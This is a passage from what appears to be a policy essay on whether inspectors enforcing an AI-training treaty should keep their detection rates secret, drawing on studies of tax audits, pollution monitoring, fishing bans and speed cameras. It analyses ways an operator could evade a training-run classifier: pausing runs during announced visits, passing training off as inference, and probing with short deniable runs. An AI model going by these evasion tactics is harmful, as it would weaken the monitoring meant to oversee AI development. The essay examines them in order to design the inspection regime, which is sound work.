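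That warning seems too pessimistic for millions of taxpayers, since the tax authority only needs ambiguity to deter them on average. It fits an AI treaty better, because only a few states could carry out a large secret training run, and if one of them likes ambiguity, the others' caution does not make up for it.

### Why insurers keep quiet about fraud

Most insurance companies publish little about how much fraud they face or how often they detect it. Earlier theory, such as Maschler's model of inspections, implied that they should commit to an auditing strategy and announce it. In *The fog of fraud*, Lang and Wambach (2013) attribute the secrecy to policyholders' ambiguity aversion. Auditing costs some insurers more than others, so a policyholder who does not know an insurer's costs cannot work out how often it checks. If she dislikes ambiguity, this uncertainty helps deter her from fraud.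 Committing to an auditing strategy would remove the uncertainty, so an insurer can do better by not committing. Lang and Wambach find that this secrecy can persist in a competitive market.

If the insurer stays silent instead of committing, some fraud continues, as violations do in the basic inspection game. Silence therefore benefits the insurer only if ambiguity frightens policyholders enough to make up for what the insurer loses by not committing.

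A treaty inspector may not have to choose between commitment and secrecy. The insurer does, because how often it checks is both what it keeps secret and what it would have to commit to. An inspector using a workload classifier can publicly commit to monitoring every chip around the clock and still keep the catch rate secret. It would then have the benefit of commitment and whatever extra deterrence ambiguity provides.

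### Hidden odds in the laboratory

In the most direct test, which is also one of the smallest, Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004, *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*) gave 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 40 shekels, about $8, and offered them another 30 if they would risk being caught and fined. Each student made 27 such choices under different conditions, and two choices drawn at random counted for real money. Taking the extra money always had a positive expected value, so a student who cared only about the average payoff should have taken it every time.

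Baker and colleagues described the chance of being caught in three ways: as an exact figure, such as 30%; as either 20% or 40%, decided by a coin toss; or as either 20% or 40%, with no odds given for either. With a fixed fine, students took the money in 57% of 132 choices under the exact figure, 45% under the coin toss and 39% under the unknown odds. When the size of the fine was also unknown, the share fell to 23%.

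The drop between the exact figure and the coin toss is the more surprising one, because ambiguity in the strict sense cannot explain it. A coin toss between 20% and 40% is a 30% chance, and anyone can work that out. The students seem to have disliked odds that came in two stages. The further drop under unknown odds, which a secretive inspector relies on, was smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time). It was also uneven, and when the average chance of being caught was 10%, students took the money slightly more often under the unknown odds (32 times) than under the coin toss (30 times).

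Shniderman and Salmon (2019), in *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, found even less support for the idea that enforcers could exploit ambiguity aversion. Their experiment, presented to participants as a decision about paying tax, tested whether people disliked ambiguity enough to make vague enforcement worthwhile. They found weak evidence of this at best.

### Low odds and high odds

One reason for such mixed results may be that the same person dislikes ambiguity at some odds and likes it at others. Horovitz and Segal draw on earlier experiments in which people facing a possible loss avoided ambiguity when the loss was unlikely and sought it when the loss was likely. Someone who has heard that the risk is about 5% imagines that it might be much higher, since it can't be much lower, while someone who has heard 95% hopes that it is lower. Horovitz and Segal therefore advise the state to be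 vague about the chance of catching a criminal, which is usually low, and clear about the chance of convicting one who comes to trial, which is usually high.

Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, looked for this pattern among 1,147 American drivers recruited online. The drivers watched short videos, filmed from the driver's seat, of a car doing 76, 82 or 86 miles an hour where the limit was 70. After each video, they estimated the chance of a ticket, rated how sure they were of that estimate on a six-point scale, and gave the chance that they would drive as fast themselves. Each step towards "very unsure" was associated with a drop of 2.5 percentage points in the stated chance of speeding, about the same as for a rise of nine percentage points in the estimated chance of a ticket.

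Among drivers who put the chance of a ticket at 18% or less, the drop was 3.4 points per step. Among those who put it higher, the drop was only about 0.9 points. By Barnum and Nagin's estimates, the effect nearly disappears at higher probabilities but never changes sign, although they describe it as reversing. They contrast low and high odds partly because an earlier laboratory experiment on tax evasion, by Casey and Scholz, did find a reversal. In that experiment, vague information reduced evasion when the chance of being caught was around 10% and increased it when the chance was around 90%.

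These drivers were reporting intentions, and the survey did not create their uncertainty. Barnum and Nagin told half of them that budget cuts had reduced police patrols and the other half that a new governor was increasing them. This changed the drivers' estimates of the risk but hardly changed how sure they felt. Uncertainty may be largely a trait that people bring with them, in which case the survey provides little evidence about whether an inspector could create it by keeping secrets.

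In a laboratory game at Purdue University, 182 participants played officers and drivers. Each officer divided monitoring between two roads and chose whether to reveal the division. Drivers always saw the total amount of monitoring, and could speed on one of the roads or not at all. Speeding was worth the risk if the chosen road had less than 40% monitoring. Hiding the division made drivers more cautious below that level, but made some of them speed above it, where drivers who knew the division mostly obeyed the limit.

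Officers who lost points when drivers sped therefore had to pay for more monitoring if they hid how it was divided, so they did better to reveal the division. Most worked this out, and revealed it in 74% of rounds. Officers could hide where the monitoring was, but their overall capability was public, so the game resembles hiding the choice of sites more than hiding the catch rate. Still, the pattern fits that of Casey and Scholz.

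It also suggests that secrecy would help an inspector whose catch rate is too low to deter violations, because vagueness can make people more cautious. An inspector whose rate is high enough to deter them would gain nothing from hiding it and may lose some compliance. A treaty on AI training could need a catch rate of 80% or more to deter violations, and in some experiments vagueness about odds that high has encouraged people to take the risk. An inspector who can catch 90% of violations would then do better to publish that rate.

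### Better detection that nobody notices

Secrecy may also prevent a better detector from deterring more violations. Shniderman and Salmon found that participants responded to changes in a known chance of punishment much as standard theory predicts, but hardly responded to changes in an ambiguous one.

An inspectee could infer a hidden detection probability from something it can see, such as the penalty. A harsh penalty might mean that the government also looks hard for violations, or that it is relying on the penalty to save money on inspections. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) ran an online experiment with 675 participants to test which inference people make.

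They put the participants into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points, worth almost €9, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. If caught, this member lost the points and paid a sanction of 100 to 1,900 points. Another member chose the detection probability from five levels between 25% and 85%, and paid more for the higher ones. Depending on the version, the sanction was set by the third member, by the member who chose the detection probability, or by a random draw. The potential taker saw the sanction but not the detection probability, and could earn a bonus for guessing that probability correctly at each level of sanction.

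Enforcers monitored more heavily at higher sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, but not when the computer had drawn it at random. The potential takers missed this connection. In both versions with a chosen sanction, their average guesses about monitoring differed by only about three percentage points between the lowest and highest sanctions. When the sanction was random, they guessed about five points less monitoring at the highest sanction than at the lowest. These averages combine opposing expectations. About 34% of takers expected heavier monitoring with higher sanctions, 33% expected lighter monitoring, and the rest expected no change or showed no pattern.

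The harsher sanctions reduced taking because participants could see them. Enforcers gave up points for the extra monitoring that came with them, but it did little to change what anyone expected. Similarly, a treaty body that spent heavily to raise a secret catch rate from 60% to 90% would catch more violators but might not deter more. If its detector became easier to evade, secrecy would also preserve the deterrent effect until someone found out.

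Friehe and colleagues' experiment had only one round, so participants couldn't learn from experience. A government that had watched an inspector for years would have more evidence. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that an inspectee will infer that the detector is strong from other signs of a determined inspector, such as heavy penalties.

### Publishing a minimum

An inspector can also be vague in one direction only. Agranov and Buyalskaya (2021), in *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, tested this with fines. They showed each of 424 students at the University of California, San Diego, cards numbered 1 to 5 and asked them to report the number on each. They then paid each student $2 times the number reported for one randomly chosen card. With no checks, 64% of students reported a five for every card, and 23% told the truth every time.

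In the other versions, students knew that there was a 20% chance of a check and that a liar who was checked would pay a fine. Agranov and Buyalskaya told one group that the fine was $5. For the other three groups, the fine was $3 or $7 with equal chance. One of these groups was told exactly that, one was told only that the fine was at least $3, and one only that it was at most $7. "At least $3" reduced lying the most. It did clearly better than the fixed $5 fine, which did not significantly reduce lying overall compared with no checks. Its lead over the other two descriptions of the $3 or $7 fine was not significant across all the cards, and appeared mainly on cards 2 and 3, where lying was tempting but not overwhelmingly so.

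In a follow-up, about half of the participants expected their own fine to be higher than average, and those who expected a higher fine for themselves lied less. The wording "at least $3" led participants to expect higher fines than "at most $7" did, presumably because it states no maximum.

The students knew their chance of being caught, so the result concerns ambiguous penalties. Applied to detection, it suggests that an inspector should publish a lower bound on its catch rate. In theory, a high enough bound deters violations whatever the inspectee's attitude to ambiguity, which the inspector would otherwise have to guess. For example, an inspector with the 90% detector could truthfully announce that it catches at least 60% of violations. With g = L = 1, that is above the threshold, so an inspectee will comply whether it assumes the best, assumes the worst or averages the odds. An inspector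 with the weak detector cannot truthfully announce a bound above the threshold.

### From students to governments

All these experiments tested individuals, mostly with small sums at stake. Baker and colleagues warn against generalising from small stakes to large ones, because people's attitudes to risk change with the amount involved. Horovitz and Segal point out that people who dislike risk also tend to dislike ambiguity, and that criminologists have repeatedly found that offenders like risk more than other people do. Those who would seriously consider a violation, such as a leader willing to gamble on a secret training programme, may therefore be the people whom ambiguity frightens least.

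A government also has analysts who can estimate the unknown odds. They can build a copy of a likely classifier, test it on disguised training runs, and report, for example, that it probably catches about a third of attempts. If the leadership accepts that figure, it will act on the average odds of detection, and secrecy will deter it only if that average is high enough. This is a reason to expect less ambiguity aversion from states than from students who have a few minutes to think. But analysts can disagree, and intelligence about another party's secret detector is rarely good enough to show who is right.

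When advisers disagree about the odds of detection, the decision may depend less on how they feel about ambiguity than on whose approval is needed. Suppose one adviser thinks the detector catches 90% of violations and another thinks 10%. If both must approve a secret run, the pessimist blocks it, and the government behaves as if it followed the worst-case rule. If either can start one, the optimist does, as an ambiguity-seeking government would. Likewise, at an AI company, a run that needs the consent of lawyers, engineers and the board is easier to deter with vague threats than one that a single executive can order. None of the experiments tested decisions of this kind, so this is an argument rather than a finding.

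The greatest difference may be that complying is not a safe choice for a state. A student who leaves the extra shekels alone keeps her 40 for certain. A state that obeys a ban on training still has to worry that its rivals, monitored by the same secret detector, will not. Suppose it would lose 2 if a rival trained undetected, and it expects the rival to try if the detector is weak. Against a 10% detector, the rival goes undetected nine times in ten, so the worst expected result of complying is −1.8. Suppose also that the state could cancel the rival's advantage by training secretly itself. The worst expected result of violating is then still −0.8, from the risk of being caught by a strong detector.

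A state that follows the worst-case rule now chooses to violate. It is as averse to ambiguity as before, but not knowing the catch rate makes compliance look more dangerous than cheating. If the inspector has the strong detector and can prove it, publishing the catch rate removes the fear of complying, because the state then knows its rivals would probably be caught too.

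## What happens outside the laboratory when the odds are hidden?

In most of the laboratory experiments on hidden odds, participants stood to lose a few dollars. The penalties are heavier in 24/7 Sobriety, an American supervision programme for offenders with alcohol problems. Offenders must take a breathalyser test at a testing site every morning and evening. Anyone who fails a test, or misses one without an excuse, goes straight to jail, typically for 12 to 48 hours. *Saving lives and reducing crime* (Kilmer, Midgette and Nicosia, 2024) reviews evidence suggesting that the programme reduces heavy drinking, arrests and deaths.

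South Dakota started the programme and counts any detectable alcohol as a violation. Montana copied it but set the limit at a blood-alcohol reading of 0.02, a quarter of the usual American limit for driving. Midgette, Loughran and Tahamont (2021), in *The Impact of Ambiguity-induced Error in Offender Decision-making*, used this difference to study how people arrested for drunk driving respond to ambiguity. After 30 days of supervision, participants under Montana's rule were 27 to 28 percentage points more likely to have committed a violation, an increase of 84% to 93%. This implies that about 30% had committed one under South Dakota's rule and nearly 60% under Montana's. The difference shrank over time but was still detectable after 180 days.

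Montana and South Dakota both told participants the limit, the testing times and the punishment. But a participant in Montana could not tell whether a particular drink would push the next reading above 0.02. Midgette and colleagues treat this as ambiguity about detection and contrast it with South Dakota, where they assume any drink leads to a failed test. They hypothesized that people facing a near-certain loss prefer vague odds, as in Casey and Scholz's tax experiment, where evasion increased when odds of about 90% were made vague.

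But Montana's limit also lowered the odds. If a beer has an even chance of failing the test in Montana and always fails it in South Dakota, the expected penalty for drinking it is half as large in Montana. Someone who just averages the odds would also drink more there, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of vagueness from that of leniency. South Dakota's odds may also have been less certain than the study assumes, since the alcohol from a small drink right after the evening test can leave the blood before morning. On the other hand, participants in Montana had to drink more to count as violators, and almost twice as many did as in South Dakota.

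The two groups lived in different states, and nobody assigned them at random. Midgette and colleagues used statistical matching and weighting to compare people with similar recorded characteristics. These methods cannot rule out unrecorded differences, such as how judges in each state chose whom to send. Randomly varying the limit within one programme would give stronger evidence, but the researchers consider it ethically and legally doubtful to jail people under randomly chosen rules.

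An earlier study, *On Ambiguity in Perceptions of Risk* (Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues, 2011), found the same pattern among young offenders. It combined a survey of college students, who answered hypothetical questions, with data on serious adolescent offenders whom researchers had followed into adulthood. Vagueness about the odds of punishment deterred some crimes when people thought punishment was unlikely, but had the opposite effect when they thought it was likely. No authority had set out to conceal these odds.

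This is some indirect evidence against the worry that ambiguity deters only the law-abiding. Barnum and Nagin point out that the data on offenders contained no direct measure of ambiguity and did not account for the situation in which someone might commit a crime. They also cite a 2016 study by Pickett and others, in which people who thought arrest more likely were less willing to offend, but ambiguity about the chance of arrest had no significant effect.

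### Audit odds in Uruguay

Tax authorities usually keep their audit rates secret. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2017), Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with one that was willing to reveal them. In 2015, Uruguay's tax authority wrote to more than 20,000 small and medium-sized firms that paid value added tax (VAT). Some received a routine letter. A larger group received the same letter with an extra paragraph giving the chance of an audit within three years and the size of the penalty for evasion.

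To vary the quoted odds without deceiving anyone, the researchers calculated the figures for each letter from a random sample of 50 similar firms. By chance, some letters quoted an audit probability of 2% and others quoted 25%, with an average of 11.7%.

Nine months later, the tax authority surveyed some of the firms. Those whose letters had not mentioned audit odds put the chance of an audit at 40.7% on average, about three and a half times the true figure. Their average guess about the penalty was 30.5% of the evaded tax, close to the actual 30.7%. The authority discloses its penalties but does not advertise its audit rate, and that secrecy may well have let the error about audits persist.

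Firms whose letters gave the odds paid 6.3% more VAT over the following year than firms that received the routine letter. Uruguayan firms evade an estimated 26% of the VAT they owe, so this amounts to cutting evasion by about a quarter. In the second year, the effect was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. Firms paid more in the first year even though this looks like the ideal case for secrecy. A firm with a deterrence threshold of, say, 25% would comply while it believed the odds were 41% and evade once it learned they were 12%. The letters lowered the average estimate, but only to 35.2%.

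The extra paragraph also reminded firms that audits happen, and the reminder could have outweighed the reassuring odds. Comparing firms that received different odds avoids this problem, because they all received the reminder. Firms told that the chance was 2% to 5% paid 8.8% more than the routine group, and those told 19% to 25% paid 5.6% more. Across the whole range, the quoted probability made no significant difference. The tax authority also wrote to about 4,000 firms that it considered high-risk, telling half that their chance of an audit the next year was 25% and the other half that it was 50%. Doubling the stated chance had little effect, if any. Bérgolo and colleagues cite a German experiment with a church tax in which letters quoting odds of 10%, 20% and 50% also had indistinguishable effects.

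Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that firms fear audits without weighing how likely they are, much as birds fear scarecrows. The deterrence threshold supports this view. A firm that evades 100 pesos of tax gains 100 if no audit follows. If an audit catches it, the firm must pay the 100 it owed anyway plus a penalty of about 31, which leaves it 31 worse off than if it had complied. The threshold is therefore 100/131, or about 76%. Firms still paid most of the tax, although a firm that cared only about its expected payoff would have evaded as much as it could even if it believed that the chance of an audit was 41%. Bérgolo and colleagues find that ordinary risk aversion does not change this prediction.

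So the firms had no calculated reason to comply, either before or after their overestimate was corrected. With a penalty of three times the evaded tax, the threshold would be 25%, and the same correction could have cost the government a lot of revenue if firms acted on the numbers. Secrecy helps an inspector most when the true odds are below the threshold, the inspectee believes they are above it, and the inspectee acts on that belief. The Uruguayan firms overestimated the odds but seem not to have acted on their estimates. A government advised by analysts would probably give more weight to a published catch rate than a shopkeeper gives to an audit rate, so the Uruguayan result offers little assurance that an inspector with a weak detector could safely disclose its catch rate.

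### A published monitoring schedule

Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides a test of publishing inspection dates. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air. A county that exceeds the limits faces costly controls on its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Many monitors collect particles on filters that technicians must change by hand, so to save money the EPA lets some of them run only one day in six. It used to publish the dates on its website a year in advance.

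Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013 using satellite measurements, which are available whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. Around monitors that ran only every sixth day, the air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap rose to more than 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and there was almost none when its air had been clean. There was also no gap around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared around monitors that closed. Little except the monitoring follows a six-day cycle, so these comparisons are strong evidence that someone was responding to the schedule.

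Local governments may have helped lower pollution on monitored days. Zou found that 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings on those days. These warnings ask residents to cut back on polluting activities. Counties with many wood-product factories were also more likely to have large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. These factories often run below capacity, so they can shift production more easily.

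Zou's evidence from monitors that closed suggests that the gap between monitored and unmonitored days came from brief cuts in pollution on monitored days, not from extra pollution on the others. The published schedule therefore made the air somewhat cleaner, but it also made the official readings too low. The legal limits apply mainly to pollution over several years, and sampling one day in six would measure that well if polluters could not tell which days were sampled.

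The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found larger pollution differences than Zou did, using data from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher on days when monitors scheduled to run every third day were off, but the results for the six-day schedule were inconclusive. These figures are less convincing than Zou's. Pollution was also about 4% higher when monitors that should run every day were off, which a published calendar cannot explain. State and local agencies could be scheduling maintenance for days when they expect bad air, but the inspector general found no proof of this. The pollution estimates also combine satellite data with ground monitor readings, so a missing reading might change the estimate even if the air was the same. Zou avoided heavily processed satellite data for a similar reason.

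On the inspector general's recommendation, the EPA stopped publishing the schedule and now gives it only to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories. This keeps the dates from factories but not from local governments, which Zou found issued more warnings on monitored days. A treaty inspector would face the same problem if it relied on a host government's technicians to maintain its detectors. The inspector general also recommended checking the monitors regularly against satellite data, which does not depend on secrecy.

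A company could see readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes. Oklahoma's environmental agency cut off its access after receiving an allegation that the company was adjusting its operations to keep the readings below the limit.

### Hiding the rate and hiding the dates

The Uruguayan and American findings concern different kinds of information. Uruguay's tax authority told firms how likely an audit was, without telling them whether they would get one, and the firms paid more tax. American counties knew the monitoring dates and used them to look cleaner than they were. The EPA could likewise announce that a monitor runs about 60 days a year and keep the dates secret. Zou's results are a reason to hide the dates, but they do not show that the EPA would gain by hiding the number of days as well.

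Even the case for hiding inspection dates depends on the threshold, the detection probability needed to deter a violation, for the same reason that concentrating visits on named sites can be worthwhile. If checks never miss a violation, random checks on one day in six give a detection probability of about 17% every day. That secures compliance every day if the threshold is 10%, but on no day if it is 50%. Published dates secure compliance on one day in six in either case.

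That one day may do some good when the violation is pollution, because people breathe cleaner air. It does much less good when the violation is a training run, because an operator can pause the run for an announced visit and resume it the next morning from a saved copy of the model. Under a treaty restricting training runs, publishing inspection dates would at most delay a prohibited run.

### When the rule itself is unclear

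Uruguayan firms knew that concealing sales was evasion, even if they did not know how often the authority would check. People can also be unsure what the rule requires. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, studied this in online experiments with 3,226 Americans. Of these, 1,620 had to move a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. They started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point for every second they took. The instructions included a rule to wait for the green light, but participants knew that nobody would punish them for ignoring it.

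In one version, the light was red for 12 seconds and then turned green, and 58% of participants waited for green. In another, it turned yellow after nine seconds and green after 12, and 39% waited for green. In both versions, leaving at nine seconds broke the stated rule and saved three points, or 15 pence. The share who left on red hardly changed, so the whole drop in compliance came from people who left on yellow.

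The remaining participants rated how socially appropriate it was to leave at different times, on a scale from 1 to 4. Leaving after nine seconds scored 1.81 on average when the light was still red and 2.49 when it was yellow. The yellow light seems to have given people an excuse. Compliance also fell to 39% when the light was still red but participants saw someone else leave after nine seconds, so a bad example seems to have given them an excuse too. Combining the two hardly reduced compliance further, which suggests that some people follow a rule until they find one good reason not to.

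Uncertainty about detection provides no such excuse, because a company that does not know whether a classifier will catch its secret training run still knows that the run is forbidden. But if it is unsure whether the run counts as training, it can tell itself, and later the inspector, that it did nothing wrong. The traffic-light experiment shows only how an unclear rule affects people who have no punishment to fear. With a heavy penalty, some would presumably avoid anything the rule might forbid, so the net effect could be smaller or even reversed.

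The yellow light also suggests another reading of the supervision study. Montana's limit was precise, but it allowed a little alcohol, and participants had to work out how much they could drink. They may have taken the limit as permission to drink and then misjudged the amount. If so, the rise in violations is little evidence of what would happen if an inspector hid how well its detector worked. To test that, a state would have to keep the limit at zero and conceal how often the breathalyser missed a drink, which neither South Dakota nor Montana did.

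An AI treaty could easily leave a similar grey area. Much of reinforcement learning, for example, consists of generating answers, which looks like inference, with weight updates in between. An inspector that hides its classifier's features to prevent evasion might also be reluctant to explain how it treats such borderline work, and operators could use that silence as an excuse. The inspector can avoid this by publishing exactly what counts as training, including borderline cases, while keeping the detection probability secret.

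## Can the inspected party find out by testing the limits?

A secret catch rate deters only while the inspectee is unsure of it. The inspectee can try to measure the rate by probing, which means committing a small or deniable violation and watching whether the inspector responds. Under an AI treaty, a probe might be a forbidden training run of a few minutes that the operator could pass off as a mistake.

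### What one unpunished probe is worth

In the running example, the inspectee complies because it thinks with probability 0.6 that it faces the strong detector. Suppose that it first commits a small violation, worth nothing in itself, and the inspector does not respond. A strong detector misses the probe 10% of the time and a weak one misses it 90% of the time, so the inspectee's belief becomes

P(strong | no response) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14.

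If the probe goes undetected, the average detection probability falls from 0.58 to 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.1, or about 0.21, well below the threshold of 0.5. A full violation then has an expected payoff of about 0.57, so the inspectee commits it. If the inspector catches the probe instead, the inspectee becomes 93% sure that the detector is strong, and complies.

Before it probes, the inspectee sees a 42% chance of an opportunity worth 0.57, so the expected gain from probing is 0.42 × 0.57 = 0.24. It also sees a 58% chance of receiving the inspector's penalty for a small violation. Probing is worthwhile if that penalty is less than 0.24/0.58, or about 0.41 of the full loss L.

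Secrecy loses its advantage in this example when the inspectee loses little by probing. The inspectee then complies only when the inspector catches the probe, which happens 58% of the time. That is slightly worse than the 60% compliance under publication, even before counting the probes as violations. Strong inspectors also do worse, because they miss one probe in ten, and each miss encourages a full violation.

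Probing has the opposite effect on the more sceptical inspectee, whose prior was 0.3. It would have violated at once against a silent inspector. If it loses little by probing, it tries a probe first. A strong inspector catches that probe nine times in ten, and being caught deters the inspectee from the full violation. The inspectee then violates in 66% of cases instead of all. A strong inspector is therefore better off when inspectees who doubt its strength can probe.

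A heavier penalty for the full violation also makes probing less useful. If the loss were four times the gain, the threshold would be 0.2, and one unpunished probe would leave the average detection probability just above that. A second unpunished probe would lower the average to about 0.11, so a patient inspectee could still get below the threshold. When g = L, most of the benefit of probing comes from the first probe. After escaping once, the inspectee gains from a second probe only if it would lose less than 16% of L by being caught.

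Since at least the 1990s, economists have considered people who learn by offending. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Playing without a rulebook*, examined optimal enforcement when individuals learn the penalty only by committing the crime. Offenders normally discover a secret penalty by incurring it. Testing a secret catch rate does them less harm, because they learn something each time they get away with a violation.

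### Small violations may be harder to see

The calculation assumes that the detector detects small violations as readily as large ones. If it detects them only half as often, a strong detector catches 45% of probes and a weak one 5%. An unpunished probe then lowers the average detection probability for a full violation only to 0.47, and probing is worthwhile only if the loss from a caught probe is less than 14% of L. If the detector detects small violations a third as often, the average after an unpunished probe is still about 0.52, and the inspectee continues to comply.

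The inspectee therefore has to choose between a safe probe and an informative one. A training run of a few minutes gives a classifier few readings, so an inspectee that escapes detection may learn little about whether a run of several weeks would be detected. A longer probe is more informative but harder to explain as an accident.

The other assumption is that the inspector visibly responds whenever it catches a probe. The inspector controls this, and can change it.

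### Learning from the inspections themselves

An inspectee can also learn without probing, by watching inspectors work. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, each September, when it breeds. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak persuaded the national fisheries service to vary its inspections at random in September 2015. The experiment covered 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together from one street market to another during the week. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure sales, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake, about 900 times in all.

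Inspections at unpredictable times reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with circuits that had no inspections. Inspections on a regular schedule reduced it by 6 points, which could be due to chance. Vendors who were inspected on a regular schedule seem to have kept selling hake in the markets that inspectors did not visit. Similarly, Zou's study found that American counties had cleaner air on published monitoring days.

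More frequent inspections did not help. Weekly visits cut sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7, although this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute the smaller effect to what vendors learned from the visits. Some started hiding the hake. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors tended to accept this excuse, even though many of the same vendors told shoppers the fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were either hiding it or passing it off as frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were.

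An inspector that judged its detection methods by how many violations it could still see would therefore have overestimated how well they worked. The inspections cut open sales of fresh hake by 18 percentage points, but sales in any form by only 13, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant.

In the model that goes with the experiment, after each visit a vendor raises her estimate of how often inspectors come and gets better at avoiding a fine when they do. Extra visits therefore raise the chance of an inspection but lower the chance that an inspection reveals the violation. In the simulations, frequent inspections do better than less frequent ones at first, fall behind while they make vendors learn faster, and do better again once there is little left to learn. The case for holding back inspections is therefore stronger for a month-long ban than for a permanent treaty. It is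 also stronger for visits than for a classifier that runs all the time, because the operator doesn't see the classifier's checks happen and can learn only from what the inspector does afterwards.

Vendors may also have learned from each other. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, 4% of vendors hid or froze their fish, while the shoppers found nobody doing so in markets further away. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) models this kind of learning with an inspection game in which people switch between violating and complying after seeing which has worked better for others. Only a few governments could carry out a large secret training run, but a government that escaped detection could tell its allies how it did so.

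### Punishing small violations heavily

The most direct way to stop probing is to penalize caught probes. In the running example, a penalty of more than 41% of the full loss, L, stops the probing and restores full deterrence. But probes are designed to be easy to deny. If the inspectee avoids half the penalties by denying its probes, the nominal penalty has to be about 83% of L.

Such a penalty is just as heavy for an operator who made a genuine mistake. It also weakens the incentive to keep violations small, since an inspectee that has decided to risk the penalty might as well risk it for a full training run. Treaty members would also have to be willing to impose it, and a government that would support sanctions over a secret run lasting months may be reluctant to apply most of them to one that lasted ten minutes.

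Traffic police usually do the opposite and let small violations go. In Ricany, a suburb of Prague, speed cameras triggered a ticket only for cars at least 14 kilometres an hour over the limit, and drivers did not know this cut-off. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used the camera records of more than a million cars to see what drivers learned about it. After a first ticket, drivers mostly slowed down to just below the official limit, whereas drivers who had worked out the cut-off would have settled just below that instead. The share of their trips above the official limit fell from 30% to 20%, and their chance of another ticket fell by 70%. Two years later, they had not gone back to speeding. An $85 fine had little more effect than a $40 one.

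Dušek and Traxler conclude that drivers learned that the limit was enforced but not the speed at which enforcement began, and that leaving the cut-off ambiguous can strengthen deterrence. This is good evidence that a tolerance can stay secret through years of daily contact with the public. Drivers who reoffended were the exception, slowing down only a little after the first ticket and more after the second, as if adjusting to the actual risk. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would probably behave more like these repeat offenders than like the average commuter, who has little to gain from finding the cut-off.

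The cut-off is even harder to find when crossing it often brings no response. Bogotá marks its speed cameras clearly but keeps secret how far above the limit a driver must go to get a ticket, and Ferro (2026), in *Behavioral responses to fines*, withholds the figure by agreement with the city. Crossing the cut-off raises the chance of a ticket by only about 27 percentage points, mainly because police officers reject unclear photographs. A driver who gets no ticket therefore cannot tell whether he was below the cut-off or just lucky. Tickets still reduced later speeding at the cameras, but they did not change drivers' overall chance of a crash, which Ferro uses as a sign of how they drove elsewhere in the city.

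### Delaying or hiding the response

An inspector can also keep quiet about the small violations it catches, so that the inspectee learns nothing from the lack of a response. It does not have to keep quiet about all of them. Suppose it responds at once to a fraction r of the probes it catches. After seeing no response, the inspectee still thinks that the detector is at least as likely to be strong as weak if

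0.6(1 − 0.9r) ≥ 0.4(1 − 0.1r),

which holds when r is at most 0.4. The inspector in the running example can therefore respond immediately to up to 40% of the probes it catches without encouraging a full violation by its silence about the others.

The inspector still has to punish those other violations later, or the inspectee can probe with little risk of punishment. But the later penalties give the inspectee the information it wanted. A state that made ten probes in a year would know at the end of it that the detector was strong if nine were penalized, or weak if only one was. Delay therefore helps only if the information comes too late to be useful, which might be the case if the inspector expects to replace its detector within the year or if the advantage from a secret training run shrinks quickly.

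An inspector that delays its response also loses some of the benefit of detecting violations early. It can limit this loss by delaying only for violations too small to matter and acting at once against large ones, but the inspectee then knows that an immediate response means the inspector considers the violation serious. Other treaty members also see nothing happen during a delay, and may start to wonder whether the inspector is doing its job. A penalty may also be less frightening if it comes a year later rather than the next day.

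### Changing or randomising the detector

What an inspectee learns from a probe goes out of date if the inspector changes its detector. Suppose that between the probe and the full violation the inspector may switch to a new detector, which is again strong with probability 0.6, and let s be the probability that it has switched. After an unpunished probe, the average detection probability is

0.21(1 − s) + 0.58s,

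which reaches the threshold of 0.5 only when s is about 0.78. Occasional changes are therefore not enough. The inspector has to be more likely than not, by a wide margin, to have changed its detector before the inspectee can act on what it learned.

Changing detectors helps more against a violation that takes a long time. A training run that spans three detectors with unrelated weaknesses has a 0.4³ chance, or about 6%, of meeting three weak ones, compared with a 40% chance of meeting a weak one throughout if the inspector keeps the same detector. But the inspector has to build each new detector, test it on many kinds of chips and tune it to avoid false alarms. A new version of the same classifier may also share the old one's weaknesses, in which case what the inspectee learned about the old version still applies.

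An inspector that has a strong method but cannot use it every day can choose each day's method at random. If each morning it independently picks the strong method with probability 0.6 and the weak one otherwise, the detection probability is 0.58 every day, and an unpunished probe on Monday gives the inspected party no information about Tuesday. The inspector could publish the 0.58, since probing could not lower it. Randomizing does not help an inspector that has only the weak detector, which is the kind that gained most from secrecy.

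The best evidence for random checks comes from Rajasthan, India, where the police ran a campaign against drunk driving in 2010 and 2011. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned police stations to different kinds of checkpoint. Some stations always used the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others rotated at random among their three best roads, and a control group held no checkpoints. About 63% of the planned checkpoints took place.

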